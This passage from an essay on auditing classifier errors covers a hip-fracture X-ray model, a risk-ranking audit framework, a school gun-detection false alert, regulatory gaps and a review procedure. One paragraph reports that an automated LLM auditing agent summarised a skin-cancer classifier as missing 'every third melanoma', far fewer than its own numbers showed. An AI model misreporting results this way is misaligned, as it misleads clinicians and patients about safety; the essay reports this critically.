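AUC also failed to reveal a much larger problem when the team tested the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford in California. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly lower than before, but at the same threshold the model missed 10 of 40 fractures. Its sensitivity (the share of fractures it detects) fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say would make it clinically unusable there. The Stanford sample is small, but the confidence interval for 30 out of 40 only reaches 86%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

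A far lower threshold of 0.0001 restored the sensitivity to about 97%, but the model then falsely flagged 12% of the unbroken hips. The team picked that threshold after seeing the Stanford results and said so. A hospital that wanted to use the model would need to choose its own threshold on one set of local X-rays and test it on another.

A claim that the model beat the radiologists depends on scoring hedged answers strictly. Radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", "likely fracture", "likely not" or "no fracture", and in the main analysis the team counted only the first as finding a fracture. When the team also counted "likely fracture", the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.969 to 0.985, with an interval of 0.958 to 1.000 that includes the model's score. The strict scoring is still sensible, because a doubtful answer leads to another scan, which the model is meant to avoid.

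An auditor also looks for exclusions. The team left out hips with metal implants, which were 27% of the X-rayed hips at Adelaide and 65 of the 146 selected at Stanford. The results therefore don't apply to patients with these implants, and a hospital would still need someone to read their X-rays.

### Ranking risks before testing

The hip-fracture study follows a framework set out alongside it in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022). Auditors first write down what the system is for and how it could fail, then score each possible failure for severity and likely frequency. In the hip-fracture audit, both scores ran from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury, death or extreme loss of trust, and 1 meant no injury and no need to intervene. A frequency of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months.

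The auditor uses the combined score to decide what to test first. Liu and colleagues warn against using it as a pass mark. One reason to avoid this is that, if the auditor multiplies the two scores, a fatal error that occurs once in six months and a harmless one that occurs several times a day both score 4.

They suggest listing the worst outcomes separately as events that should never happen, comparable to operating on the wrong limb. They also describe hard-stop thresholds, minimum levels of performance agreed in advance. If the system falls below one while in use, the hospital withdraws it immediately and discusses the reasons later.

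They count a right answer as an error if it clearly comes from flawed reasoning, because such answers predict future errors. Their example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the model did best on patients doctors had already diagnosed.

Such cases are worth reporting, but adding them to the error count would make the total impossible to interpret. They also tend to be judgement calls. An auditor can instead test for the flaw directly, as in the comparison with and without drains. Liu and colleagues also recommend looking at cases the model got right, since a pattern among the errors means little if it also appears among the correct answers.

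### A crisp packet and a gun alert

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Maryland flagged a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps. The system, made by Omnilert, searches school camera footage for objects that look like firearms. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 pm and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. Police arrived at 7:23. The student told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

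Nobody claims there was a gun, so the alert was a confirmed error by the definitions used here. Descriptions of it still differed widely. Omnilert said that the system had worked as intended, that its own staff had verified the image, and that the image still looks like a gun to most people. Police showed the image to the student, who said, "It looked like a bag of chips." The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* lists the case as an "alleged false positive". Education Week's opinion piece *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025) objected to counting such an outcome as a success.

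Part of this dispute is about what the system is required to do. If its job is to send anything that might be a gun to a person, the design accepts some alerts like this one, and the audit should limit how many there are. If its job is to report guns, the alert is a failure. An auditor can't test the claim that the system "worked as intended" until somebody has written down which job was intended.

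The evidence on the error's severity is mixed. Omnilert's staff made the same mistake as the software, which suggests the confusion was understandable, but the school district's staff, who also received a short video, got it right within two minutes. An independent panel could judge how obvious the error was if it had the image, which Omnilert has declined to release, citing its privacy policy.

The state's inspector general for education also investigated and, according to The Baltimore Banner, found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand rather than to the packet itself. This possible explanation doesn't excuse the error.

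The same report found no bias, on the grounds that the software analyzes objects and not race or gender. This is weak evidence, because a model can make more errors on one group without receiving race as an input, as the tests of CLIP on portraits showed. To settle the question, an auditor would need false-alert rates for different groups of students, which can't be calculated from a single incident.

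False alerts are hard to avoid when the object is rare. When half the X-rays showed fractures, one of the hip-fracture detector's 192 alarms was false. At the 14% fracture rate found among emergency patients, its published accuracy implies that about one alarm in 18 would be false. Guns in schools are much rarer. Suppose gun-detection software checks one frame a second from each of 7,000 cameras for eight hours a day, and wrongly flags one frame in ten million. It would raise about 20 false alerts a day while being right on 99.99999% of frames.

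The district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The false-alert rate isn't quite the same figure, because it depends on whether alerts about toy weapons count as false. A security director in Charles County, another Maryland district, told The Baltimore Banner that his district had no false positives with Omnilert. But he also described alerts about students playing with toy weapons, so he apparently doesn't count those as false. An auditor comparing the two districts would have to apply the same definition of a false alert to both.

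Whether to exclude a missed gun depends on what is being audited. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student while the school's Omnilert system was running. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), the company said the gun was never in view of the cameras that ran the software. An audit of the image model would exclude this case because the model had no image of the gun to classify. An audit of whether the school can detect guns would count it as a miss, and probably the most important one.

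The harm from a misclassification also depends on the procedures around the model. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, and the inspector general recommended reviewing that number. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* says the inspector general's report also found that schools lose control over alerts once the police are involved. Charles County sends alerts only to its security team, so the same misclassification would probably have done less damage there. At Kenwood, the cancellation at 7:06 seemed for eleven minutes to have prevented the harm. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting errors even when another safeguard prevents the harm, because other sites may lack it.

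In November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers, as Matthews (2026) reported in *What is Omnilalert?*. So a court may have to decide who is responsible for what followed the alert.

### What law and standards leave open

The law gives auditors limited help with definitions. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers to state their accuracy and the metrics they used. It sets no minimum figure and doesn't define a misclassification. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

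ISO/IEC TS 4213, an international specification, covers how to measure and report classifier performance, but not which errors a particular client should tolerate. A supplier of model A could report either 80% or 88% as its accuracy, so the figure is only useful with a description of how the labels were checked.

Liu and colleagues note that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, the reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI, make an analysis of error cases a minimum requirement. Researchers still decide how to sort the errors and who should do it.

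### A labelling procedure

Most of the choices that could change a verdict are harmless if the auditor makes them before seeing any results. The written rules should cover which pictures count, which answers are acceptable, what makes an error major, and how large a difference matters. Hu and colleagues set a good example by choosing their distortions without using any model's score. They compared 50 available image changes with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision. Forty-five matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could be varied smoothly. The researchers kept one for each hazard, which left eight.

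Severity rules should describe things that reviewers can see. Before the hip-fracture team looked at subgroups, a radiologist defined a mild displacement as up to one thickness of the bone's outer layer and a severe one as more than half the width of the bone. For tilted vehicles, a rule might count any non-vehicle answer as a major error. When reviewers meet a case that the rules don't cover, they can add a rule, as long as they date it and apply it to every picture.

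Reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from which model, or which was the reference label. In the two-model case, they could see each picture with the candidate names in random order and mark every correct name. Auditors should also mix in pictures on which the model matched the label, because reviewers who know that every picture is disputed may start looking for excuses.

Those matches also need checking, because a model can repeat a wrong label. A small sample may not be enough to settle A's lead over B, which is only 20 answers after review. If reviewers check 100 of A's 800 matches and find three wrong, the 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, or between 8 and 68 wrong answers among the 800. The auditor would have to check most of the matches for both models. Until then, A's lead on major errors is also provisional, since some matches may be major errors.

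Two people should judge each answer separately, and the report should give their agreement on right versus wrong and on minor versus major. A third person can settle the disagreements. Agreement on minor versus major is especially important here, because changing 11 ratings is enough to put A's lead in doubt.

The report should list every excluded picture with the reason, and show how the result would change if the exclusions counted as errors. It should also keep the models' exact answers and confidences, so others can score them by different rules. This is possible even when the pictures are confidential. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues can't share their X-rays, but they offer the model and the readers' classifications on request.

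The next table estimates the reviewing time for the two-model case. It assumes that two reviewers see each answer, take one minute each, and disagree on a tenth of the answers.

| Step | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Agree on the rules with the client | One or two days |
| Hide the source of each answer | A few hours of programming |
| Review 370 apparent errors | 12 hours |
| Review 100 matches per model | 7 hours |
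| Settle 57 disagreements, at five minutes each | 5 hours |
| List exclusions and save raw answers | Under an hour |

The reviewing takes about 24 hours. Checking all 1,630 matches instead of 200 would add about 60 hours, including the time to settle the extra disagreements. Specialists would make this much more expensive, so it makes sense to use them only for classes that non-specialists can't tell apart.

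### When simpler scoring is enough

Many evaluators will find this too slow, and they have a reasonable argument for skipping it. Peychev and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy strongly predicted the share of severe errors across their 962 models. They concluded that it is still a valuable measure, even though it understates how good models are. They also described expert review as slow and inconsistent. Someone choosing five candidates from a hundred models can probably rely on top-1 accuracy.

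That finding is much less useful for choosing between two similar models. A trend across 962 models can have exceptions, and A and B would be one. B has the higher top-1 accuracy, but 43% of its confirmed errors are major, compared with 25% of A's. "Severe" in that study also meant unexplained, which isn't the same as major. The trend also doesn't measure how confident a model is when it makes a severe error, and that confidence determined the last row of the first table.

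Automated audits can also save time. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, which uses language models to choose suitable metrics and distortions and then runs the tests. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs less than 50 cents. ModelAuditor warned that lighting, zoom and overconfidence were weaknesses of a skin-cancer classifier that a clinic might use with smartphone photographs. The classifier then did considerably worse on a separate set of less tidy photographs, which supports the warning.

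Its written conclusion was less reliable. A modest change in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, so it missed 53% of the melanomas. ModelAuditor's summary stated that the model would miss "every third melanoma", which was too low even for the original lighting, where it missed 41%. A reader who saw only the summary would have thought the classifier much safer than it was, so somebody should check the text of an automated audit against its numbers.

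Reviewing a small sample of apparent errors can also show whether a full review is worth the money. Suppose a model must reach 95% accuracy and has 400 apparent errors on 1,000 pictures. To pass, it would need reviewers to overturn at least 350 of them. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel overturned or set aside 44% of the apparent errors it examined, and the same share here would leave 224 errors. If a random sample of 50 shows that the labels aren't unusually bad, the auditor can fail the model without reviewing the other 350.
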